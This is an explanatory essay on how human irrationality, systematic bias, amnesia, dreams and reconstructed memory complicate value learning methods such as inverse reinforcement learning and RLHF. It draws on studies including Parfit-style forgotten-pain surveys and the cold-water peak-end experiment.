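# Human irrationality and limited self-knowledge as a problem for value learning

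## What value learning assumes about people

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from what they do and say, so that nobody has to write the objective down in advance. This would be useful because most of what people care about lacks the clear measure of success that chess has. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. An engineer can try to write a formula that scores the task from the robot's sensor readings, but the robot will often score well without doing what anyone wanted.

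Value learning is part of a wider field called value alignment. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of "value alignment" varied widely and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. "Preference" is easier to define. It means a person's ranking of one outcome above another. People show preferences when they choose, state them when asked, and endorse or reject them on reflection, and the three may not match.

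Most value learning methods assume that a person has stable preferences, acts on them roughly rationally and can report them. But people forget, misremember, misread their own motives and are influenced by others. How much these failings matter depends on exactly what a method assumes.

### From dinners to a reward function

A system that plans a woman's meals might have months of records of what she eats, such as salad on Monday and Tuesday, then pizza on Wednesday after a late train. From these, it has to infer what she would like to eat, which is not quite the same as predicting what she will eat next.

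Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the problem using three terms. A reward function R assigns each situation or outcome a number for how much a person wants it, such as 1 for salad and 0 for pizza. A policy π specifies what she would do in every possible situation. A planner p is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π. Given this R, a perfectly rational planner would produce a policy of choosing salad every night, while a planner affected by fatigue would produce one of choosing pizza whenever a late train leaves her tired.

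Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. To connect the two, IRL needs a planner, which is a model of how a person turns a reward function into behaviour. Suppose a woman orders pizza on a Wednesday when she is tired. If the system assumes a perfectly rational planner, the order is evidence that she wants pizza on Wednesdays, but if it assumes a planner that weakens with fatigue, the order is poor evidence of anything she wants.

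Copying her would be easier, and much IRL research aims only for that. A meal planner that predicted her orders and placed them for her would need no theory of what she wants, but it would order the pizza too. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes imitation, which can at best match human performance, from capturing what people care about, which could let a system do better for them than they do for themselves.

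Developers of language models infer preferences from ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A meal planner trained this way would show people two menus and ask which looks better, instead of inferring their preferences from their dinners. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built for simulated robots and video games, raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. One neural network, the reward model, learned to give scores that fit those picks, while another learned to act in ways that earned high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious formula. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that developers also train on preferences that language models generate.

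RLHF treats a person's click on one of two responses much as IRL treats observed behavior, as a choice that gives evidence of what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this treatment to almost anything a person does around a robot. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen that over letting the robot carry on. Someone who gives an instruction has chosen that sentence over others. Shoes lined up by the door are also evidence, since somebody chose to line them up. In every case the system needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a way of matching those options to outcomes. It then assumes that the choice was approximately rational.

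### The Boltzmann model

"Approximately rational" has a standard mathematical form, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its utility (how much the person wants it):

P(option) = exp(β × utility of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all options

The number β measures how rational the person is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that she chooses uniformly at random at β = 0, and that her choices approach perfect rationality as β grows without limit. If salad has a utility of 1 and pizza 0, then at β = 1 she chooses salad with probability e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or about 73%. At β = 3, the probability rises to 20.09 ÷ 21.09, or about 95%.

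The formula uses only the product of β and the utilities, so tripling the gap in utility between salad and pizza at β = 1 would also have produced 95%. Her choices between these two dishes therefore fit a mild preference for salad and careful choosing just as well as a strong preference and careless choosing. The system has to assume one or the other, though it ranks salad first either way.

For two options, the formula is also the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models in RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as an approximation that often works well, in which each answer has a hidden strength and raters' picks reflect that strength with some noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the model more cautiously as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. The scores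 have no absolute meaning, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

Jeon and colleagues showed that if we know only that a person gets, on average, within some distance of the best available reward, the Boltzmann distribution adds the least further information. That is a reason to use the formula when we don't know how people decide. Armstrong and Mindermann report that it fits several data sets better than its rivals, but this is far from enough to establish it as a theory of human choice. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) name the three most common models in IRL as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation (a related model for sequences of decisions), and hold that the real relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of them. Fitting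 data with a model of the person that is false in some respect is called model misspecification. Every model of a person is false in some respect, so what matters is how much harm the misspecification does.

### Random error and systematic bias

Errors do little harm if they are random. Suppose that the woman follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, that the system knows this, and that each slip towards pizza is independent of the last. Her share of salads may be well away from 73% over ten dinners, but over a thousand it will usually be within a percentage point or two. The system can invert the formula to estimate the gap in utility as ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), where s is the share of salads, and this estimate becomes more precise with more dinners.

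In the next example, she also has a systematic bias, which is a departure from rational choice in a predictable direction. She is tired at every dinner, and tiredness adds 2 to the appeal of pizza when she orders, without changing what she wants. Pizza then counts for 2 and salad for 1, so she orders pizza 73% of the time. A system that assumes only random error infers that she prefers pizza by the same amount that she actually prefers salad. The table shows its estimate of the utility of salad minus that of pizza, with one approximate standard error. The true value is 1 throughout.

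| Dinners observed | Random error only | Random error plus tiredness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 ± 0.71 | −1.0 ± 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.0 ± 0.23 | −1.0 ± 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 ± 0.07 | −1.0 ± 0.07 |

More data shrinks the margin of error in both columns, but in the right-hand column the estimate gets closer to the wrong answer. Pooling data from many diners would help only if their biases pointed in different directions, and even then it would recover their average taste rather than hers.

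Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, criticise the standard model for assuming that a person's errors are independent. Suppose someone can walk to work by route A, B or C, and takes A four days in a row even though B is the shortest. The model still predicts B for day five, because it treats each day's detour as an independent error. People are more consistent than that, whether from habit, bias or limited ability to calculate. In this example the person's goal is already known, and the model only has to predict the route. When the goal is unknown, as it is for the meal planner, four days of route A push the estimate towards a preference for route A. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise point out that inference that assumes noisy rationality goes wrong when people repeat their mistakes.

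RLHF makes the same assumption about raters. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is clearly better. This accounts for inattention, but not for raters who share a bias, such as preferring whichever menu has the better photograph.

### Three claims about the person

The Boltzmann formula models a person as a self-directed rational optimiser who occasionally makes mistakes. This combines three separate claims: that her aims are her own, that her actions serve those aims, and that she knows what they are. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

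Suppose a delivery app spends a year steering a user towards one brand of energy drink, using methods she would resent if she knew about them. She now buys the drink at the best price and truthfully says she wants it. She knows her aim and acts effectively on it, but the aim may not be her own. This kind of influence can happen without anyone planning it. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, describes how the scholar Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Trump rallies for her research and then found white nationalist propaganda and Holocaust denial in her YouTube queue. She concluded that an algorithm built to hold attention offers increasingly extreme material. Her experience is evidence of what the algorithm offered, but not that it changed what any viewer wanted.

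A person can know her own aims well and still act in ways that don't serve them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a smoker who smokes only because he wrongly believes that the effect on his health is negligible. Similarly, someone who wants to eat less sugar may eat a cereal bar every morning because she wrongly believes it has none. Sometimes people simply lack the computing power to choose better. *Inferring Human Values*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a research grant to the Oxford researcher Owain Evans, points out that people often plan worse routes than Google Maps does because they cannot compare as many paths.

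The claim that people know their aims is false for anyone still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. The taste is her own, and sampling widely is a sensible way to find it. But inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that assumes near-optimal choice will wrongly infer preferences from her early experiments.

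They also asked what an observer can recover from seeing the learner's choices but not the enjoyment that follows them. One kind of learner they considered is "no-regret", meaning that her average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can find her best option simply by betting on whatever she chose last. Over time, its total loss exceeds the bound on her own by at most one unit. No algorithm can guarantee to recover the rest of the reward function, and in the worst case the accumulated error keeps growing in proportion to time. If a diner settles early on curry, for example, the observer learns little about how she ranks noodles against soup. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can estimate the whole function well, once a convention fixes the scale, if the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula and her estimates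 of her own rewards converge on the truth. The observer can then use the frequencies of her choices. In their models, an observer can thus overcome a learner's initial ignorance of her own aims, provided that she eventually learns them correctly.

Some would deny that a person already has an unknown preference about something they have never tried. A commenter on the essay *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought* gives the example of escamoles, ant larvae used in Mexican cooking, which the commenter has never eaten. Trying them would reveal what they are like to eat, but the commenter thinks it is an empty question whether someone who turns out to like them always liked them. If that is right, a meal planner has no fact to infer about whether someone likes escamoles until that person has tried them.

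### The argument and what would refute it

The following argument that irrationality and weak self-knowledge stand in the way of value learning combines points from different authors.

1. Value learning needs a link from behaviour or reports to preferences.
2. Memory, dreams, introspection and outside influence disturb that link.
3. The disturbance is systematic.
4. Nobody can fully correct it from behaviour alone.
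5. So what people really want is hard to infer.

Skalse and Abate state the need for a link (1) explicitly, saying that inferring a reward function from a policy requires a model of how the two relate. Armstrong and Mindermann add that without some assumption about the planner, the probability of a given behaviour under a given reward function is undefined. Refuting this would require a system that learned what people want without assuming anything about how wants are expressed. A brain scanner would not be enough, because someone would still have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting. It is easier to avoid the premise than to refute it, either by settling for imitation or by giving up preferences as the target of alignment, as critics in the vein of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommend.

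Several sources each support part of the claim that the link is disturbed (2). Armstrong and Mindermann list forgetfulness and false beliefs among the effects of limited cognitive capacity, and the Future of Life Institute adds procrastination, addiction and impulse in its summary. McKinlay and colleagues observe that autonomous systems may shape the development of human values as well as act on them. People's reports of what they want are no more reliable than their choices. Chan and colleagues say they simulated people partly because an experimenter who asks subjects for their reward functions, and is wrong about the biases in their answers, will stay wrong about what they want. The evidence on amnesia, dreams and introspection has to come from psychology. Evidence that these failings do not affect the particular choices and reports a system uses would count against the premise. For example,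 a woman might forget that she ate curry last Tuesday but still order it as often as ever, so her choices would still show her preference.

The claim that people err in systematic ways (3) is the best documented part of the argument, though the evidence is not as strong for every source of error in the list. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as well known, citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Chan and colleagues name hyperbolic discounting (weighing the immediate future too heavily), loss aversion and the illusion of control, among many others. In Davey's example, most people asked at bedtime value getting up early to exercise, but in the cold of the morning they value staying in bed. The premise would be false if such errors were scattered evenly around what each person wants, so that they cancelled out over many occasions. Theories of "resource rationality" offer the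 objection that many apparent biases are a sensible use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is possible but think it would be extremely difficult to exploit in practice. Even if the objection succeeded, it would change the account of the planner without making the errors random.

Premise (4) concerns correction from behaviour alone. Davey reports a question from Evans about someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party when a friend invites them. Was that a bias, or do they value living for the moment? Evans considers telling the two apart difficult or even impossible in general, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove a version of this claim that holds even for a system that favours simple explanations. Richer records do not obviously help. Suppose the meal planner logs stress as well as food, and finds that its user chooses salad on 73% of calm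 evenings and pizza on 73% of late ones. It can now predict her choices on both kinds of evening, but the log still doesn't show which kind reflects what she wants. A method that could separate bias from preference using behaviour alone would refute the premise.

Methods that use outside knowledge of a person's bias do not refute this argument, but they limit what it implies. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference at all. Assuming the right type of bias often worked much better, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Some biases even made preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way however much he valued speed, while a short-sighted driver revealed his preference by leaving the road to overtake only when he valued speed highly. Because the experimenters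 chose the biases themselves, their results show how useful a correct model of a person is, but not how to get one.

The conclusion (5) is that inference is hard but not impossible, and that difficulty might not matter even if every premise held. A rough model of a person's biases may be good enough, or the task may not require much accuracy. A meal planner that has found her favourite dish can still be useful if it is wrong about her fourth favourite. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with systems that plan cities or help to run companies, where ordering every option correctly matters more. It is also hard to check whether an inference has succeeded. The Future of Life Institute funded research that was to compare algorithms' inferences with people's own judgments about their preferences, and that comparison is only as reliable as the judgments.

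## Amnesia and dreams

People usually forget details but remember the general pattern. A woman who cannot say what she ate last Tuesday still knows that she usually eats out on Tuesdays and that she dislikes olives. Amnesia causes much greater memory loss. A person with anterograde amnesia cannot form new memories after the event that caused it, such as a brain injury, while a person with retrograde amnesia has lost memories from before it. Many patients have both. Amnesia mainly affects episodic memory, the memory for particular events at a particular time and place. Patients often keep their habits and their general knowledge, including facts about themselves.

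Anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, causes more trouble for a system that learns from behaviour than retrograde amnesia, the loss of old ones. Someone with retrograde amnesia can try a curry, enjoy it and order it again next week, but someone with anterograde amnesia may never find out that she likes it, and she cannot correct the system's record of what she chose. People who are dreaming also want things and act with poor access to their own past, but this ends when they wake.

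### Choosing without a remembered past

Some philosophers and psychologists hold that agency requires episodic memory. On this view, an agent makes plans and answers for what she has done, so she has to see herself as the person who acted yesterday and who will live with the results tomorrow. Someone who can neither recall yesterday nor picture tomorrow would have only passing impulses. If that were true, an observer could learn little from an amnesic patient's choices, because they would not reflect lasting preferences.

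The patient known as K.C. had damage on both sides of the brain to the hippocampus, which episodic memory depends on. According to *What Are Memories For?*, a review of research on memory and decisions by Biderman, Bakkour and Shohamy, he could give no details when asked what he would be doing the next day. Other patients with similar damage gave fewer details than healthy people when they tried to imagine a birthday party in a year's time or a holiday next month, although not every study has found this.

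The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012) that people like K.C. remain selves and agents. They keep their character and values, know facts about their own lives, and can care about what happens to them. If agency depended on episodic memory, they should have lost all of this when they lost that memory. A defender of the stricter view can reply that knowing facts about one's past is different from remembering the experience. That is true, but the defender still has to explain why the difference matters for agency, and not only for what a life feels like.

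Experiments on patients' decisions mostly support Craver. In several studies that Biderman and colleagues review, patients chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They discounted the later reward much as healthy people do, whereas someone stuck in the present would always take the immediate one. When patients chose between foods, their choices agreed with the preferences they had stated earlier. This is encouraging for a meal planner, because a person who has lost her memory for events can still make simple choices that show what she wants.

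But the way she made those choices may have changed. The patients took much longer than healthy people to choose between foods, so a system that treated hesitation as indifference would underestimate how much they cared. Healthy people became more willing to wait for a larger reward when an experimenter prompted them to imagine spending it. The same prompt had no effect on amnesic patients in one study, but in another, which used prompts personal to each patient, several became more willing to wait.

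Amnesic patients have most difficulty learning from results over many trials. In the Iowa gambling task, a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks offer large wins and even larger losses, while the other two offer small wins and smaller losses, so the second pair is better over time. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks. In two studies amnesic patients did not, though a third study suggests otherwise. Heavy losses still raised the patients' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, as they did in healthy players, so the patients were not indifferent to losing. A system that assumed they were approximately rational would conclude that they liked the bad decks or did not mind the losses.

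Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved guarantees for people who are still learning their own tastes. Those guarantees may not help here, because they depend on the person eventually finding out what she likes, and some amnesic patients may never do so.

Patients with amnesia can get good results without deciding in the usual way. In a two-step task, each first choice usually led to one pair of options and occasionally to another. Healthy people took this structure into account. The patients relied more on repeating whatever had just been rewarded, yet they won about as much. An observer who looked only at their winnings would have the wrong idea of how they make decisions, and could then mispredict their choices in a task where repeating the last success was a bad idea.

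### Liking a forgotten choice

All of this assumes that a patient's preferences stay the same while she chooses. Choosing may itself change them, since people tend to rate an item more highly after choosing it over a similar one. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains this as a way to relieve the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people infer what they like from what they have done. Both theories require the person to remember the choice, so studying amnesic patients is a good way to test them.

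Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, ran that test on 12 patients with anterograde amnesia and 12 people of similar age and education. Each participant ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked. The experimenter then paired the 4th-ranked print with the 10th and the 6th with the 12th, and asked which pair the participant would rather hang at home. The experimenter made this choice less conspicuous by placing it fourth in a series of six. After naming foreign cities for a few minutes, the participants ranked the prints again according to how they felt "right now".

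The patients moved the prints they had chosen up by an average of 1.13 places and the rejected prints down by 1.20, so the gap between them grew by 2.33 places. The gap grew by 1.98 places in the control group, a difference well within what chance could produce. In a second set of prints, which nobody had been asked to choose between, those that started at the same ranks hardly moved.

The patients did not remember choosing. Neither group did much better than chance at picking out the four critical prints from the 15. But when participants identified a print correctly, the controls correctly said whether they had chosen or rejected it 91% of the time, compared with 44% for the patients. Guessing would have scored 50%. Participants who identified fewer of the prints tended to show more change, though the correlation was statistically significant only for the controls.

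Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a choice can change what someone likes even if she doesn't remember making it. They allowed that the change might have happened when the patients chose, while they still had the choice in mind. Either way, this would complicate value learning, because a system that asked someone to choose between two dishes would change her tastes by asking, and she could sincerely tell it that nothing had influenced her.

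The result has not held up well. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) applies a criticism by Chen and Risen, who showed that ratings can spread apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman really likes print A at 7 out of 10 and print B at 5, but random error makes her first rate both at 6. She is then likely to choose A. When she rates them again, A will average 7 and B will average 5, so the gap has grown from 0 to 2 although her tastes are the same. The second set of prints in the 2001 experiment does not rule this out, because there was no choice in that set to show which print the first rating had probably undervalued.

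To separate real change from this effect, Chammat and colleagues had participants rate holiday destinations twice and choose between similarly rated pairs. For half the pairs, the choice came between the two ratings, and for the other half, after both. A choice made after the second rating cannot have influenced it, so any gap that opens up in those pairs must be an artefact. Among 20 healthy participants, choosing between the ratings produced a larger gap than choosing afterwards, but only for choices they later remembered correctly.

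The same team then tested 12 patients with amnesic mild cognitive impairment, a memory disorder caused in these patients by degenerative disease. Like the earlier patients, they showed a large gap after choosing. But the gap for forgotten choices was no larger than when the choice came last. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, according to a Bayesian analysis.

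That is moderate evidence from a small group. These patients had only moderate shrinkage of the hippocampus, and their memory loss was probably less complete than that of some patients in the earlier study. They were also correct about only 27% of their choices, when guessing would have given 25%, so many of their "remembered" choices must have been lucky guesses. To address this, Chammat and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter test that also considered whether patients felt they remembered, and found the same pattern. A change in preference could also produce what looks like a memory, because a woman who has come to like Rome more is more likely to guess that she chose it. The team tried to limit this by counting a choice as remembered only if the participant was right about both destinations in the pair.

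The 2001 experiment therefore no longer gives good grounds for thinking that forgotten choices change what people want, and Biderman and colleagues give the same caution. If the artefact explains the result, the patients' choices revealed a liking they already had, which their first ranking measured badly. That would be good news for value learning, because a system could combine ratings with choices to get a better estimate than either would give alone.

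### Pain that will be forgotten

Amnesia raises a different problem when the forgotten event matters in itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the best-known case in 1984. You are in hospital for an operation that surgeons can only perform without anaesthetic, and afterwards they give every patient a drug that erases the last few hours. You wake up and cannot tell whether you have had your operation. The nurse knows you are one of two patients, but has to check which. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Parfit expected people to hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, since that pain would be over, even though it would mean much more pain in their lives as a whole.

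Lee, Shardlow and colleagues (2022), in *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*, put a version of this to adults and children. They described an illness that erases a patient's memory of the week she has it. Some patients receive ten painful treatments during that week, and others receive one the week after. Participants imagined waking up recovered, not knowing which kind of patient they were. Of 45 adults thinking about themselves, 82% hoped they had already had the ten treatments. When the same adults considered what would be best for someone else, 64% favored the ten earlier treatments, which was not reliably different from an even split.

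The team then had some adults read that they would never remember the lost week, and others that they soon would. With permanent amnesia, 78% hoped for the ten past treatments, compared with 50% when the memory was about to return. In a further experiment, which made it clearer that the patient knew her memory would return, the figures were 73% and 54%. Among those who expected to remember and preferred the single future treatment, the most common reason by far was that one treatment would be less bad than remembering ten. Most of those who still preferred the ten said that they had already happened. Children aged seven to eleven never reliably preferred the ten past treatments, and the youngest seemed mainly to compare the number of treatments.

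Forgetting therefore makes a past pain more acceptable to many adults. But these participants were comparing a past pain with a future one, so their answers reflect both the benefit of forgetting and the relief that the pain is over. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, avoided this problem by putting both options in the past or both in the future. They asked 325 adults to compare one hour of intensely painful radiation therapy, which the patient would remember after a night's sleep, with ten hours that she would never remember. The two treatments worked equally well. Some participants said which result they hoped to hear from the nurse, and others said which patient they would rather be. The table shows the share who preferred the ten forgotten hours.

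| | "What do you hope to hear?" | "Who would you rather be?" |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment still to come | 14% | 10% |
| Treatment already over | 41% | 27% |

When the treatment lay ahead, 86% of participants wanted the shorter one, and the promise of forgetting mattered little. When it was over, the share willing to have suffered ten times as long in order not to remember it rose from 14% to 41%. Shardlow and colleagues had assigned participants to the versions at random, so this gap suggests that at least a quarter of them would have given one answer before the treatment and the opposite answer after it. The wording of the question also seemed to matter, but that difference could have been due to chance.

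The team also checked whether people were picking at random for lack of a preference. They gave 89 new participants the case in which the treatment was over, this time letting them say that they did not mind. Forty-two preferred the remembered hour, 29 preferred the ten forgotten hours and 18 were indifferent. About 60% of those who had chosen the forgotten pain switched once it rose to somewhere between 20 and 25 hours, while roughly a quarter of each group said they would never switch.

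Some of their reasons concern whether the person who suffered is the same person who is now answering. Ten of the 29 who preferred the forgotten pain said that if they could not remember it, in some sense it had not happened to them. Six of the 42 with the opposite preference said they would rather not lose parts of their lives, even painful ones.

An observer who wants to know what the patient prefers therefore has to decide when to ask her. A hospital system that learned from satisfaction forms would use only answers given after treatment. Patients who had forgotten ten hours of pain would not complain about it, so the system could learn that long, painful treatments were acceptable if patients forgot them. A patient would object during the treatment, but the forms would not record her objection, and none of these studies asked anyone to answer from the position of a patient in treatment.

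There is a good argument for asking the patient beforehand, when she can weigh both the treatment and the memories and her answer can still affect what happens. Her later indifference to the pain may be mostly because she can no longer do anything about it. In a study by Latham and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues describe, people had a weaker preference for pain to be in the past when the story let them change the past. But dread may influence a patient too much while she waits for treatment. Shardlow and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes accepted a worse pain immediately to avoid waiting for a milder one, and Shardlow and colleagues could not tell how much of their own result came from dread.

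On balance, her earlier preference should decide which treatment she gets, because she holds it when she still has to go through the treatment. Her later preference should decide what is still open afterwards, such as whether anyone tells her how long it lasted. This is a judgement about whose wishes should count, and further surveys would not remove the need for it.

### What people want in their dreams

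Dreams raise the same problem of which state to rely on, since what someone wants while asleep may not matter to her once she wakes. Suppose a woman who left school twenty years ago dreams that she is late for a school exam and is desperate to get there. Her desire depends on a false belief about her life and disappears when the belief does, so it would be a mistake to infer that she wants to sit exams.

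Other dream wants are harder to dismiss. If the same woman dreams that she has quit her job to open a bakery, and is disappointed when she wakes, no obvious mistake explains the wish away. Many dream researchers think that dreams draw on people's waking concerns. But an observer has only her account of the dream, which she gives from a memory that fades quickly. If she decides over breakfast that she would like to run a bakery, her waking judgement is better evidence than the dream that prompted it. If she laughs the idea off, the observer needs a reason to trust the dream over her. It is unclear what that reason could be, because the observer can check the dream only against her waking choices and reports. A system that learns preferences should therefore not count dream wants in their own right.

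Dreams can still affect what people do when they are awake. In *When Dreaming Is Believing* (2009), Carey Morewedge and Michael Norton asked commuters to imagine various events happening the night before a flight. They said that a dream about a plane crash would be more likely to affect their travel plans than an official warning or a conscious thought about a crash. In other studies in the paper, people treated a dream as more meaningful when it suited what they already believed or wanted.

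Participants in the flight study only imagined a dream and predicted what they would do, so the study did not measure whether people actually cancel flights. If such dreams do lead people to cancel, they are another source of error for an observer trying to infer what people value. A woman who cancels her trip after a nightmare may want to see her sister as much as ever but now believe that the flight is dangerous. A system that assumed her beliefs had not changed would wrongly infer that she cared less about the visit. If people mainly act on dreams that suit them, a dream that leads to action is better evidence of their waking wishes than of any hidden ones.

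People can also be influenced from outside while they sleep. In *Olfactory Aversive Conditioning during Sleep Reduces Cigarette-Smoking Behavior* (2014), Anat Arzi and colleagues exposed sleeping smokers to the smell of cigarettes together with a foul smell. This is aversive conditioning, in which a person learns to avoid something that has repeatedly been paired with something unpleasant. The smokers smoked less over the following days, and the effect was stronger when the smells were paired during a stage of light sleep than during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreaming happens. The same procedure did not reduce smoking when people were awake for it.

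A drop in smoking does not show what happened to the smokers' preferences. The procedure brought a smoker's behaviour closer to what she wanted if she wanted to quit, but further from it if she enjoyed smoking and did not want to stop. IRL would treat both cases alike, because the number of cigarettes falls in both.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen particular memories by playing sounds during sleep. In *Promoting subjective preferences in simple economic choices during nap*, Sizhi Ai, Yunlu Yin and colleagues (2018) played the spoken names of snacks to napping people and found that their preference for those snacks increased. An observer would see only the later choices and could not tell that a recording had influenced them.

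The snack and smoking results need independent replication before anyone designs a system around them. Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues (2015) used a related technique, playing sounds during a nap to reinforce training against social bias. Humiston and Wamsley (2019) repeated the experiment and failed to reproduce its main result. Both studies measured automatic associations, not what people wanted, so the failure does not refute the work on snacks or cigarettes, but it does show that effects of this kind can be fragile.

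### Whether rare states matter

One could object that severe amnesia is uncommon, that hardly anyone acts on a dream, and that a meal planner could serve millions of users, none of whom had amnesia like K.C.'s. If a system failed only in such cases, its designers could handle them separately, for instance by asking a carer.

The objection is largely right about severe amnesia but less convincing for milder memory loss. Mild cognitive impairment is common in old age, and doctors routinely give sedatives that leave patients able to respond during a procedure but with little memory of it afterward. The surveys about forgotten pain also recorded the views of healthy adults, who had to imagine the amnesia but reported their own preferences. Those preferences depended on whether the pain was in the future or the past.

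Healthy people also forget many of their choices. In the experiments by Chammat and colleagues, the 20 healthy volunteers correctly recalled fewer than half of the choices they had made in the same session, and the older people who served as controls for the patients recalled 36%. If a system asks its users to confirm what they chose last month, or why, they often won't remember.

Choices can also be hard to interpret when a person's memory is healthy. Biderman and colleagues describe someone who sees falafel on a restaurant's menu but does not try it, and on a later visit has an excellent salad there. Her memory links the two dishes through the restaurant, so the next time she sees falafel on a menu, she orders it. An observer would conclude that she likes falafel, but she has never tasted it and expects to like it because she remembers the salad.

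## Distorted and false memories

When people remember an event, they rebuild it from an incomplete record. *Remembering what you did* (Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar, 2026) describes this as a rough form of Bayesian inference, in which a person combines the trace of the event he has kept with what he already believes. The fainter the trace, the more his memory reflects what he usually does. The paper's example is someone looking for his keys, who vaguely remembers seeing them in the bedroom but knows that he usually leaves them in the kitchen. Suppose that, based on habit alone, there is a 60% chance that they are in the kitchen and a 5% chance that they are in the bedroom, and that he is four times as likely to have this vague memory if he left them in the bedroom. The kitchen is still three times as likely (0.60 against 0.05 × 4 = 0.20). If the memory were vivid, and he were a hundred times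 as likely to have it if he left them in the bedroom, the bedroom would be about eight times as likely as the kitchen.

Confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of their past or their reasons, is an extreme case. After an operation on a brain aneurysm, a shopkeeper known as B.E. kept claiming that he had recently done stocktakes for other shops, often ones he had never worked for. He had earned extra money from stocktaking before the operation. Mazor and colleagues suggest that such patients retrieve a corrupted record that still feels familiar, and fill in the rest from their general knowledge of themselves.

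Healthy people also rely on reconstructed memories when they choose. A person deciding what to order may recall a few times she ate a dish and judge it by those, a strategy that *Developmental changes in memory structure and precision* calls episodic sampling. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode is while she lives through it, and remembered utility is how good or bad it seems when she recalls it. If she chooses by recall, her choice reveals remembered utility. A system that treats the choice as evidence of experienced utility assumes that she remembers accurately.

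### The cold-water experiment

Adding pain to the end of an episode should make the whole episode worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat this rule as a logical principle. The simplest measure that satisfies it is the sum of the discomfort at every moment, so nine painful injections are worse than seven by the pain of the extra two.

When people judge a past episode, they often break the rule that adding discomfort makes it worse. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which participants read discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. Participants judged an episode rated 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than one rated 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second was the same episode with five more minutes of discomfort. The worst and last ratings together accounted for 94% of the variance in their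 judgements, and the episode's length for only another 3%. Psychologists call this the peak-end pattern, and colonoscopy patients showed it too. Their procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how bad they later said the procedure had been.

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether the pattern could lead people to choose more pain. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more as the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. They rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two (69%) chose the longer one.

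After 60 seconds, the average discomfort rating was about 8.4 in the shorter trial and 8.3 in the longer one, where it then fell to about 5.7. If discomfort was worst at the 60-second mark, the average of the worst and last moments was 8.4 for the shorter trial and 7.0 for the longer one. The peak-end pattern therefore predicts that students would remember the longer trial as less unpleasant, even though it added half a minute of discomfort at roughly 7. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, six chose the shorter trial and five chose the longer one.

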